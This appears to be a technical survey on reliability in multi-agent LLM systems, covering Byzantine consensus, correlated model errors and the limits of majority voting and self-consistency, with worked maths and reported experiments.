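The proof first shows that some starting position leaves both decisions possible. Otherwise, two starting positions that differ only in one party's input would lead to opposite decisions. But that party might stop before it sends anything, and then the others couldn't tell the two positions apart. The proof then shows that from any undecided position, some order of delivering the messages leaves the decision open, so an unlucky series of delays can postpone it forever.

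Fischer and colleagues didn't think this made agreement impossible in practice. A protocol can rely on timing assumptions, or it can use random choices to reach a decision with probability one. Timing assumptions are awkward for AI agents because one may answer in seconds while another may work for hours, so any deadline will sometimes cut off an honest agent that is still working.

### Replicating a service

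*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) showed how to run a service, such as a file system, on 3f + 1 machines when up to f of them may behave arbitrarily. The protocol is safe however long messages take, and clients eventually get replies as long as delays don't keep outgrowing its timeouts.

Although the protocol uses signatures, it needs at least 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate f faulty ones, because honest replicas may be slow to answer. The faulty replicas may never answer, so with n replicas, the system must be able to proceed after hearing from n − f. But the silent replicas may be honest and slow, and all f faulty ones may be among those that answered. The honest answers must outnumber the faulty ones, so n − 2f must be greater than f, which means n must be greater than 3f.

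A request goes through these steps:

1. A client sends the request to one replica, the primary.
2. The primary gives the request a sequence number and sends both to the other replicas, the backups.
3. Each backup that accepts the number says so to all the other replicas.
4. A replica that has the primary's message and matching ones from 2f backups announces that it is ready to commit.
5. A replica that has 2f + 1 matching announcements carries out the request, once it has finished all the earlier ones, and replies to the client.
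6. The client accepts a result when f + 1 replicas have sent it, because at least one of them must be correct.

With four replicas and one fault, steps 4 and 5 each need three replicas to match. Any two groups of three share at least two members, at least one of which must be honest. An honest replica never supports two different requests for the same number. If a request takes too long, the backups replace the primary with the next replica in line.

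In a benchmark that imitates software development, the replicated file system took 3% longer than the standard one and 26% longer than the same file system without replication.

### Honest agents that differ

Castro and Liskov require all replicas to be deterministic and to start in the same state. Correct replicas that carry out the same requests in the same order then have to give the same answers, so any replica that gives a different one is faulty. Even file timestamps can make correct replicas differ, because two replicas read their clocks at slightly different moments. To prevent this, the primary proposes a time and the backups check it by a fixed rule.

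Honest agents can disagree about which action to take, not only about timestamps. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (He and Yu, 2026) describes two agents responding to a database that is short of disk space. One proposes deleting a temporary directory and the other proposes clearing a cache. Both actions may be acceptable, but they don't match. If seven agents give seven different acceptable answers, the client never receives the f + 1 identical replies it needs, and the system loses liveness even though no agent is faulty.

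He and Yu propose having several verifiers certify that an action is acceptable, so that proposals needn't be identical. This resembles the solution for timestamps, except that the verifiers use judgement instead of a fixed rule. Accepting one agent's proposal can also mean passing over better ones. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, give an example in which four of seven agents vote for the leader's mediocre answer although others have proposed better ones.

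Agents can agree more easily on a short verdict, but a few liars can then swing the result when the honest agents disagree. Lamport and colleagues accepted this risk for generals because traitors can swing a vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and in that case neither plan is clearly bad. On a question of fact, however, a near-even split means many honest agents are wrong, and the liars can tip the vote to the wrong answer.

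Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found such an attack on their own protocol. Ten agents judge a claim. Of the eight honest ones, five vote that the evidence is insufficient and three that it supports the claim. Two attackers also vote for "support", which ties the vote at five each. The protocol's published tie-break rule then picks "support" and certifies it, even though the 3f + 1 bound requires only seven agents to tolerate two faults. Xu and colleagues fixed this by requiring the winning verdict to lead by at least one vote.

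### Counting mistakes as faults

An honest agent can also be wrong, and the classical theory has no category for that. One option is to count a wrong answer as a fault. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) does this because other agents can't tell an honest mistake from an attack.

The limit of f faults then has to cover every agent that is wrong on a given task, and that number is hard to bound. In the maths tests by Lee and colleagues, even the stronger agents' first answers were right only about 80% of the time. If seven agents each err independently on 20% of tasks, more than two of them are wrong on about 15% of tasks. On those tasks, a guarantee that tolerates only two faults no longer applies, even though nobody is attacking. The majority may still be right; for example, four right agents would outvote three wrong ones.

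*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats wrong answers as crash faults, in which a machine stops. Tolerating f crashes takes only 2f + 1 machines. But a crashed machine doesn't send a wrong answer, and protocols designed for crashes, such as Paxos and Raft, will copy a wrong value to every machine. In a group of five agents, three correct ones can outvote two mistaken ones if a trusted program counts the votes, but this is ordinary majority arithmetic and still depends on no more than two being wrong.

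Jo and Park distinguish honest mistakes from faults, but they have to assume that honest agents' answers are never much worse than a known probability distribution would predict. This assumption would be hard to check for a new kind of task.

Mistakes may not occur independently. Castro and Liskov assume that machines fail independently, and to make this more plausible they recommend giving each machine different software, a different operating system, a different password and a different administrator. Even separately written programs can share bugs because, as a 2020 blog post on their paper notes, developers are prone to make similar mistakes. Agents built on one model have much more in common than separately written programs do, so their errors may be highly correlated. He and Yu describe a hypothetical case in which three monitoring agents from one model family all mistake a brief timeout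 for a hardware failure and trigger an unnecessary switch to backup machines.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Suppose a company asks seven agents what a contract costs per year. Seven is 3 × 2 + 1, so the protocol can tolerate two arbitrary faults. Ordinary code runs the protocol, because agents often fail to agree on a number when they are only prompted to do so (Anand and Pappas, *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, 2026; *Can AI Agents Agree?*, 2026).

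The contract's price list is in thousands of dollars, but this is stated only in a footnote. The five honest agents all miss the footnote and answer $4,200 instead of the correct $4.2 million. An attacker controls the other two, which send each agent a different figure.

After three rounds of messages, the five honest agents hold identical lists of seven values. Five of the values are $4,200, so the honest agents all agree on that majority value. Each one's answer has also reached the others unaltered, so the protocol has met both of the generals' conditions and reports success. If the agents were replicas in Castro and Liskov's protocol, the client would need three matching replies and would get five.

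The theorem holds here and protects the honest agents from the two liars, but it doesn't protect them from a mistake they share. Castro and Liskov acknowledge that their method can't mask a software error that occurs at every replica. Lamport and colleagues make a similar point about inputs. If a sensor is faulty, the protocol ensures only that every processor uses the same reading, which may be meaningless.

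If the other two agents had been honest and read the footnote, they would have answered $4.2 million and been outvoted five to two. Adding three more agents that miss the footnote would let the system tolerate three agents that send false messages instead of two, but the answer would still be $4,200.

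## How shared errors limit voting

The five honest agents that agreed on $4,200 had all missed the same footnote. Voting corrects fewer errors when voters are often wrong on the same questions, but the classical theory of voting assumes that this happens only by chance.

### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a jury that decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote, where each juror is right with probability p, independently of the others. As the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below one half.

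A short calculation shows how fast this happens when p is above one half. Take an odd number of jurors. In any pattern of votes with a wrong majority, more than half the jurors make the less likely choice, so the pattern has a probability of at most (p(1 − p))^(N/2). Exactly half of the 2^N possible patterns have a wrong majority. Therefore

chance of a wrong majority ≤ ½ × (4p(1 − p))^(N/2)

Since 4p(1 − p) is less than one, the bound shrinks exponentially as N grows. If p is 0.7, the bound is 5.7% for 25 jurors and less than 0.01% for 101.

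### What correlated votes are worth

When votes are not independent, we can measure their dependence with r, the correlation between any two votes, counting a right vote as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The correlation is zero if one voter's error makes another's no more likely, and one if the voters always fail together.

Each vote has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of votes has covariance r × p(1 − p). Adding these up over all the voters gives the variance of the share of right votes:

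p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

For independent voters, the variance would be p(1 − p) divided by their number. The correlated panel therefore varies as much as a panel of this many independent voters:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies this derivation to repeated answers from language models. Statisticians have long used the same correction for surveys that interview people in clusters, because neighbours tend to resemble each other.

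Thirty voters with r = 0.3 are equivalent to 30/9.7, or about three, independent voters. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is about 3.3 here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this limit for panels of AI judges.

The formula requires the correlation between judges' errors, which is easy to confuse with agreement between their answers. Accurate judges agree mostly because they are right. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the judgements of two models that reason by default seemed much more correlated than those of other models. The difference disappeared when the calculation treated items with correct responses separately from items with incorrect ones.

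The effective number describes how much the share of right votes varies, and this doesn't settle how often the majority is right. Suppose every voter is right 80% of the time and r is 0.25, so that even a huge panel is worth only four independent voters. Its accuracy still depends on where the correlation comes from:

| Source of the correlation | Accuracy of a very large vote |
|---|---|
| On a random quarter of tasks, all voters copy one answer; otherwise they err independently | 95% |
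| Tasks vary smoothly in difficulty | 90% |
| Voters are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of tasks and 40% of the time on the rest | 80% |

The first case comes from *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), which uses it to show that the effective number alone doesn't cap the gain from voting. For the second, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, give a formula. They assume that each model's error depends on a normally distributed difficulty that all models share, plus some noise of its own. With endlessly many models, the error rate settles at

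Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

where e is one model's error rate, ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the common difficulty, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A ρ of about 0.44 produces the r of 0.25 in the table.

### A model's favourite answer

The third case in the table is close to what happens when one model answers the same question many times. Each sample is an independent draw from the model's probability distribution over possible answers. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give.

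If a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win. A model that gets a particular yes-or-no question right 40% of the time has a 15% chance of getting it right by majority vote with 25 samples, and about a 2% chance with 101.

Larger votes can therefore do worse than smaller ones. On the mix of tasks in the table's last row, a single sample is right 80% of the time, and a vote of five samples is right 86% of the time. Five samples are enough to fix almost all the errors on the easier tasks. Adding more mostly removes the occasional correct answers on the harder tasks, so accuracy falls to 83% with 25 samples and eventually returns to 80%.

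### Common causes

Engineers who design redundant machinery often use a model that matches the first row of the table. They assume that a fixed fraction β of each part's failures has a common cause that disables every copy at once, and that the other failures are independent. If each part fails with probability Q, extra copies can remove nearly all the independent failures, but the common ones still occur with probability βQ. Redundancy therefore can't reduce the failure rate by more than a factor of 1/β.

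Shared failures matter more as the replicas get better. Suppose β is 10% and three replicas vote. If each replica fails on 10% of tasks, the vote fails on 3.3%, slightly more than the 2.8% it would fail on if failures were independent. If each fails on 0.1% of tasks, the vote fails about 34 times as often as it would with independent failures.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software failures can have common causes too. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the programs vote on each output. The scientists hoped that the teams would make different mistakes.

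Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program used simulated radar readings and other settings to compute 241 yes-or-no values, including whether to launch an interceptor.

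The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers accepted a program once it had passed 200 random tests, and they used different tests for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Then they ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

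The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

To test whether the programs failed independently, Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate the chance that none of the 27 would fail on a given input, and the chance that exactly one would. The remaining probability is the chance that two or more would fail together. A blog post, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), calculates that independence predicts 127 such failures, a tenth of the actual number. The observed count was 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

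The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the task. More than one student overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. This fault caused one program to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. The common faults the researchers analysed first each appeared in programs from both universities, so shared teaching can't fully explain them.

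The test assumes that a program is equally likely to fail on every input. If some inputs are harder than others, programs will fail together on the hard ones even if the students who wrote them never influenced each other. Knight and Leveson thought this was one possible explanation. Another was that debugging catches individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions.

### The dispute over the result

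Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the finding. They objected that the students who wrote the programs had followed no common development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

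In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can also make programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA study had never tested whether failures were independent. They argued that UCLA's specification ran to 64 pages, compared with six for their own, because it dictated algorithms and data structures, which left the programs less room to differ.

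A NASA-led experiment tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part. But neither side had compared development methods directly, so the critics could still be right that a stricter process would reduce shared failures.

One critic also argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if the failing programs produce similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is true of a flight computer, but the critic's argument is stronger for an AI system that can pass a disputed question to a person.

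Their reply also shows that voting helped despite the shared errors. On average, votes among three of their programs failed on about 40 inputs per million, compared with 700 for a single program. In NASA's experiment, voting cut the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. But 40 failures per million is still about 40 times the rate expected if the three programs had failed independently, which was about one per million.

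### The same job for coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five coding tools and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

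Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, though a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in programs written in different languages and by different companies' models, and many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

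Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and found that voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They call this the strongest evidence to date for N-version programming with coding agents. But one program's 10,469 failures make up more than half of the failures across all the individual programs. Without it, the average program fails about 173 times, so most of the improvement comes from outvoting one outlier. At least 5% of groups failed 419 times, the maximum for any group, because voting couldn't remove a mistake that two of the three members shared.

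In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on more varied work, using 224 programming-contest problems, five languages and three kinds of prompt. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. They chose problems of medium difficulty and discarded programs that failed three basic tests, so the exact percentage depends on this selection. Errors were more correlated on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a backup is most needed.

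The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, but most had the same underlying flaw. They used overall figures, such as the size of a grid, to answer a question about how the values were arranged on it. Counting only the programs that fail the same tests can therefore understate how much the programs' errors have in common.

### When two models are both wrong

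The largest study of shared errors covers far more models but simpler tasks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and how 71 models answered 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

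When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice would give 33%, since each question has three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, and random choice would give 13%. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

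Kim and colleagues then looked for characteristics that predict agreement. A shared developer added 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm, and a shared architecture added 7.6 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and architectures. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added 5.5 points. Kim and colleagues also summarise a study from the same year by Goel and colleagues, which likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. That study used a measure that adjusts for accuracy and takes into account the probabilities models give to each option.

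This doesn't necessarily mean that strong models are wrong together more often, because the measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, and strong models have fewer of those. The questions that remain may also be unusual. If the answer key is wrong, for instance, two excellent models will agree on the right answer and the measure will count their agreement as a shared error.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less. Both results can be true because Kim and colleagues measured whether models pick the same wrong answer, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether programs fail the same tests more often than expected from their failure counts. In the programming study, weaker models often made the same simple mistakes, such as using a method too slow for large inputs, and the strongest models avoided them.

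### Panels of models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated the effective number for a real panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items and the best single judge on 71.8%. With independent errors, the majority would have reached about 94%. Across four datasets, the methods that Kohli tried for giving accurate judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap.

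The correct answer to each item was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, and a third of the items were drawn from those people disagreed on most. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible readings. But the panel also did no better than its best judge on a task with clearer answers, scoring 88.7% to that judge's 91.2%.

In the most recent measurement, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 four-option questions on Colombian law (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, October 2026). When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905 alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

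Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answers but that voting can't recover them. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence for their conclusion, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. Comparing the vote with what independent errors would have produced is more informative. The models' average accuracy was about 0.75, so a majority would have been right about 99% of the time if their errors had been independent. The actual vote fell short of that, but it was still more accurate than 11 of the 15 models, so it would have helped someone who didn't know which model to trust.

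On some of the hardest questions, the models' errors had shared causes outside the models. Two questions referred to a document that the researchers hadn't supplied, and adding a sixteenth model would not have fixed that. Another depended on a court ruling too recent for the models' training data, and a fourth had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

### Does mixing model families help?

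Mixing model families helps, but errors remain far from independent. In tests by Nogueira and colleagues, votes among five programs from a single model achieved 24% of the gain that independent errors would allow, while votes that mixed models achieved 44%. Changing the programming language had a smaller effect, and changing the prompt had almost none. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) also found that, of the changes they tried, only mixing families lowered the correlation within a team enough for the team to exceed its ceiling.

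Using models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors are independent, though. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families but were equivalent to only about two independent judges. On the Colombian questions, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to those of Gemini 3.1 Pro than to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. That comparison includes right answers, so two accurate models would look similar even if their mistakes were unrelated.

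Mixing models can also mean adding weaker ones, and the loss in accuracy may outweigh the gain in diversity. The best pair of models in the programming study reached a reliability of 0.97, but one of the two, GPT-OSS, reached 0.98 alone. Turkmen and colleagues choose models by how much new information each one adds to those already selected. On two sets of exam questions and one of film reviews, this worked better than picking the most accurate models. The method requires a set of questions with known answers, which can also be used to check whether the best single model beats the vote.

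### Open-ended work

Multiple-choice tests can overstate how often agents would agree on a wrong answer in ordinary work. With three wrong options, even unrelated mistakes match a third of the time. When agents have to write out a number or a program, their mistakes can differ in thousands of ways, so unrelated ones rarely match.

However, different wrong answers don't prove that the errors are independent. On free-form maths problems, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that distinct wrong numbers made teams look more diverse without making their errors less correlated. The 34 contest programs with 16 patterns of failure are similar. Two agents might also write quite different reports from the same misleading web page, and comparing the reports wouldn't reveal their shared source.

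Kim and colleagues also tested a task without a fixed list of answers, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions. They measured each model's error by subtracting a human rating from the model's rating. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. But the human rating was the same for every model, so any quirk in it counts as an error that all the models share.

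Multiple-choice tests also give every model the same complete question. Deployed agents have to decide what to look up, which tools to call and when to stop. Differences in those choices could make their errors less correlated, while a shared plan or source could make them more correlated. We can't tell from exam questions which effect is larger.

Designers can measure the correlation on their own tasks if they have cases with known answers. If two agents each fail on 20 of 100 cases, independent errors would produce four joint failures on average, and 12 would mean that r is 0.5. Measuring r gets harder as agents improve, because joint failures become rare. If each agent fails on 1% of cases, the expected number of joint failures in 10,000 cases is one if errors are independent and 11 if r is 0.1. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software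 Reliability*, argue that no feasible experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. Critical aircraft systems were usually required to fail at most once in a billion hours, and testing a single machine for that long would take more than 100,000 years.

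## Experiments on voting over whole answers

The easiest way to get several voters is to ask one model the same question several times. With enough attempts, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, so voting helps only where that answer is right and a single attempt is sometimes wrong. How often voting helps depends on the model, the questions and the format of the prompt.

### Self-consistency

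Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the standard method:

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Sample many responses, with enough randomness that the reasoning differs from one to the next.
3. Extract the final answer from each response, ignore the reasoning and return the most common answer.

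The method relies on correct answers matching each other more often than wrong ones do. Several lines of reasoning can lead to the same correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. Voting also needs answers that software can compare, such as numbers or option letters.

Wang and colleagues sampled 40 responses per question and compared the most common answer with the answer from a single response in which the model always chose the likeliest next word. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, which meant 41% fewer errors, and that of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 60.1% to 78.0%. A much smaller model, UL2-20B, solved 4.1% of the problems with a single response and gained 3.2 points from voting. Weighting each answer by the probability the model assigned to its response was no more accurate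 than a simple count.

### Gains on reasoning models

Voting has less room to improve models that reason by default. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Its accuracy rose from 98% with one sample to 99.6% with 15, at about 15 times the cost. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, given 250 questions that require combining facts from several documents, gained 0.4 points from 20 samples, or one more right answer.

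Loo also reports that Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly beyond 15 samples, and takes this as evidence that voting can harm strong models. But a second model picked the most consistent answer from the samples, so that model may have caused the drop rather than voting itself.

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) used a plain majority vote over five samples on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Six strong reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, gained between 0.4 and 1.7 points, while two small models gained 3.9 and 4.9. Ku attributes the smaller gains to strong models repeating their mistakes. The six strong models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of questions.

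Gains in points can be misleading when few errors remain. GPT-5's first answers were wrong on about 28 questions, and the vote corrected 18 of these without making any right answers wrong. But GPT-5 scored 98.8% in a separate run with one answer per question, only 0.2 points below the vote, so the gain may look large only because its first answers in the voting test were unusually poor.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison because it tests the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. On all five benchmarks and for both model sizes, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%.

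In Althoubi's tests of eight models on MATH-500, taking eight votes removed about a quarter of the errors for the reasoning models and for the others alike. Accuracy rose less for the reasoning models (1.1 points, against 3.5 for the others), which had fewer errors to correct. Reasoning makes the remaining errors more alike, which should make voting less useful, but it also leaves fewer questions that a model usually gets wrong. In the Qwen3 comparison, fewer than half the samples were right on 14% of questions with reasoning on and on 37% with it off.

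On these benchmarks, self-consistency still corrects some of a reasoning model's errors, but it usually raises accuracy by a point or two while using five to fifteen times the compute. Whether the gain justifies the extra compute depends on how serious an error would be.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to judge 500 factual claims and varied the number of votes from 2 to 1,000. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, as it did for the mix of easier and harder tasks in the previous section. Extra votes helped on one claim, which GPT-3.5 judged correctly 67% of the time. They hurt on another, where it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time.

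To show how the two kinds of question combine, Chen and colleagues analyse a test with two possible answers per question. A share α of the questions are easy, and a single sample gets them right with probability p₁, above one half. The others are hard, with probability p₂, below one half. With K votes,

accuracy = α × M(p₁, K) + (1 − α) × M(p₂, K)

where M(p, K) is the chance that most of K independent votes are right if each is right with probability p.

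Suppose half the questions are easy, with p₁ = 0.85, and half are hard, with p₂ = 0.4. Increasing the number of votes from one to three raises accuracy by 8.9 points on the easy questions and lowers it by 4.8 on the hard ones. Increasing it from five to seven raises accuracy by only 1.5 points on the easy questions, because the vote already gets nearly all of them right, and lowers it by 2.8 on the hard ones. Overall accuracy is 62.5% with one vote, 64.6% with three and 63.9% with seven, and it approaches 50% as more votes are added.

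When accuracy rises and then falls like this, the best number of votes is the odd number nearest to

2 × ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

In the example, this gives three votes. If 80% of the questions were easy, it would give nine. Accuracy can instead fall at first and then rise if each vote is correct only slightly more than half the time on easy questions and almost never on hard ones.

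Voting can also raise average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. A vote over 64 samples raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. The averages rose because accuracy on a few questions improved a lot, by up to 70 points. Qwen's result is more informative because Llama was barely better than guessing.

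Bahuguna found that trusting the vote only when the samples agreed didn't work. When at least three-quarters of Qwen's samples gave the same answer, that answer was right only 52.5% of the time. Stronger models may have a similar problem. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study of financial questions by Zhang and colleagues, in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were right about nine times in ten. Most of their errors were on questions where they gave nearly the same answer however the researchers worded the question.

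A designer can therefore use questions with known answers to choose a number of votes that works well on average, as Chen and colleagues do, but this doesn't identify which new questions are hard.

### Thirty agents that answer before they reason

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, ran the largest of these experiments, with about 68 million responses. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30 copies of the same model.

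The title refers to the psychologist Ivan Steiner's classification of group tasks. In a disjunctive task, such as a maths problem, the group can succeed if one member finds the answer and the others recognise it. In a compensatory task, such as guessing a quantity, the group averages its members' estimates so that their errors may cancel.

The prompts told agents to give their final answer first and then explain it in at most four lines. This is the reverse of the order in self-consistency. These are the average results on the five disjunctive benchmarks:

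| Benchmark | One agent right | Vote of 30 right | At least one of 30 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 34.3% | 34.3% | 54.4% |
| GSM-Hard (the same with larger numbers) | 18.0% | 19.1% | 28.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 29.7% | 32.1% | 47.1% |
| MMLU-Hard (exam questions) | 52.4% | 52.9% | 67.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 83.1% | 83.7% | 88.4% |

With 30 agents, the chance that at least one is right is 5 to 20 points higher than with one agent, but voting adds almost none of that to accuracy. To test whether the agents behave like repeated draws from one distribution, Fortuna and Bertalanič estimated how often each model gave each answer to each question, then simulated votes by drawing answers at random from those frequencies. The simulated accuracies differed from the real ones by 0.48 points on average, so the agents did behave this way.

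Making the answers more varied didn't help either. Raising Qwen2.5-7B's sampling temperature, which makes its output more random, increased the chance that at least one of 30 agents solved a graduate-level science question from 33.3% to 47.5%, but the accuracy of the vote fell from 30.8% to 29.3%. The extra variety mostly produced more wrong answers, and the occasional right one was outvoted.

These results don't contradict the gains that Wang and colleagues found, because self-consistency relies on separate lines of reasoning that might lead to the right answer, and an agent that answers immediately has none. Two of the 13 models, gpt-oss-20b and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, reasoned first despite the answer-first prompt. They gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from a vote of 30, while every other model changed by a point or less. Some of the DeepSeek model's responses hit the length limit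 before they finished, so part of its gain may come from outvoting the unfinished ones.

In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B wrote about 285 tokens per response on GSM8K and answered 90.1% of problems correctly with one sample and 93.4% with a vote over 16 samples. On MATH-500, the vote raised its accuracy from 67.9% to 74.4%. The same model was among those that gained nothing from voting in the answer-first experiment.

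A vote among different models was much more accurate than its average member but less accurate than its best. Fortuna and Bertalanič used half of the questions to search for the best five-model team and the other half to test it. The team scored 83.2%, while its members averaged 61.0% and the best of them, gpt-oss-20b, scored 86.8% alone.

### Letting agents revise

After the first vote, the agents had two rounds in which they could revise their answers. In each round, an agent saw the start of its own previous response and the start of each teammate's. Revision raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 34% to 61%. The gain was almost the same with one teammate (26.5 points) as with 29 (26.6 points).

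Adding even one teammate may have helped less than letting the agent answer a second time. In an example from Fortuna and Bertalanič, two agents work out how many logs will heat a house from 12 to 32 degrees if each log adds 5 degrees. The first agent answered 6 and then calculated the correct answer, 4, in its explanation. The second also answered 6, but its explanation contained a different mistake. In the next round both answered 4. The first agent could have corrected itself without a teammate by rereading its explanation, while the second copied the first agent's reasoning.

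The experiment can't separate these two effects, because no agent revised alone. But a single agent with five times the token budget gained 12.4 points on GSM8K, so extra thinking probably explains much of the improvement. The two models that already reasoned before answering also gained relatively little from revision, 3.2 and 6.7 points across the five benchmarks with teams of five.

Larger teams sometimes did worse after revising, possibly because several teammates with the same wrong intermediate result can draw the others towards it. Increasing the team size from 5 to 30 agents lowered final accuracy for six of the 13 models and raised it for three.

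### Averaging estimates

For the compensatory task, the agents answered 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The team's answer was the geometric mean of its members' estimates, and it counted as right if within a factor of ten of the reference value. One agent was right 31.6% of the time, and a team of 30 was right 33.4%.

Averaging removes only the part of the error that varies from one sample to the next. Measuring errors in powers of ten,

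mean squared error = B² + V/N

where B² is the average squared bias, V is the variance between samples on the same question and N is the number of agents. The bias on a question is the error that would remain after averaging endlessly many samples. It made up about 87% of the squared error, so even an infinite team could remove only the other 13%.

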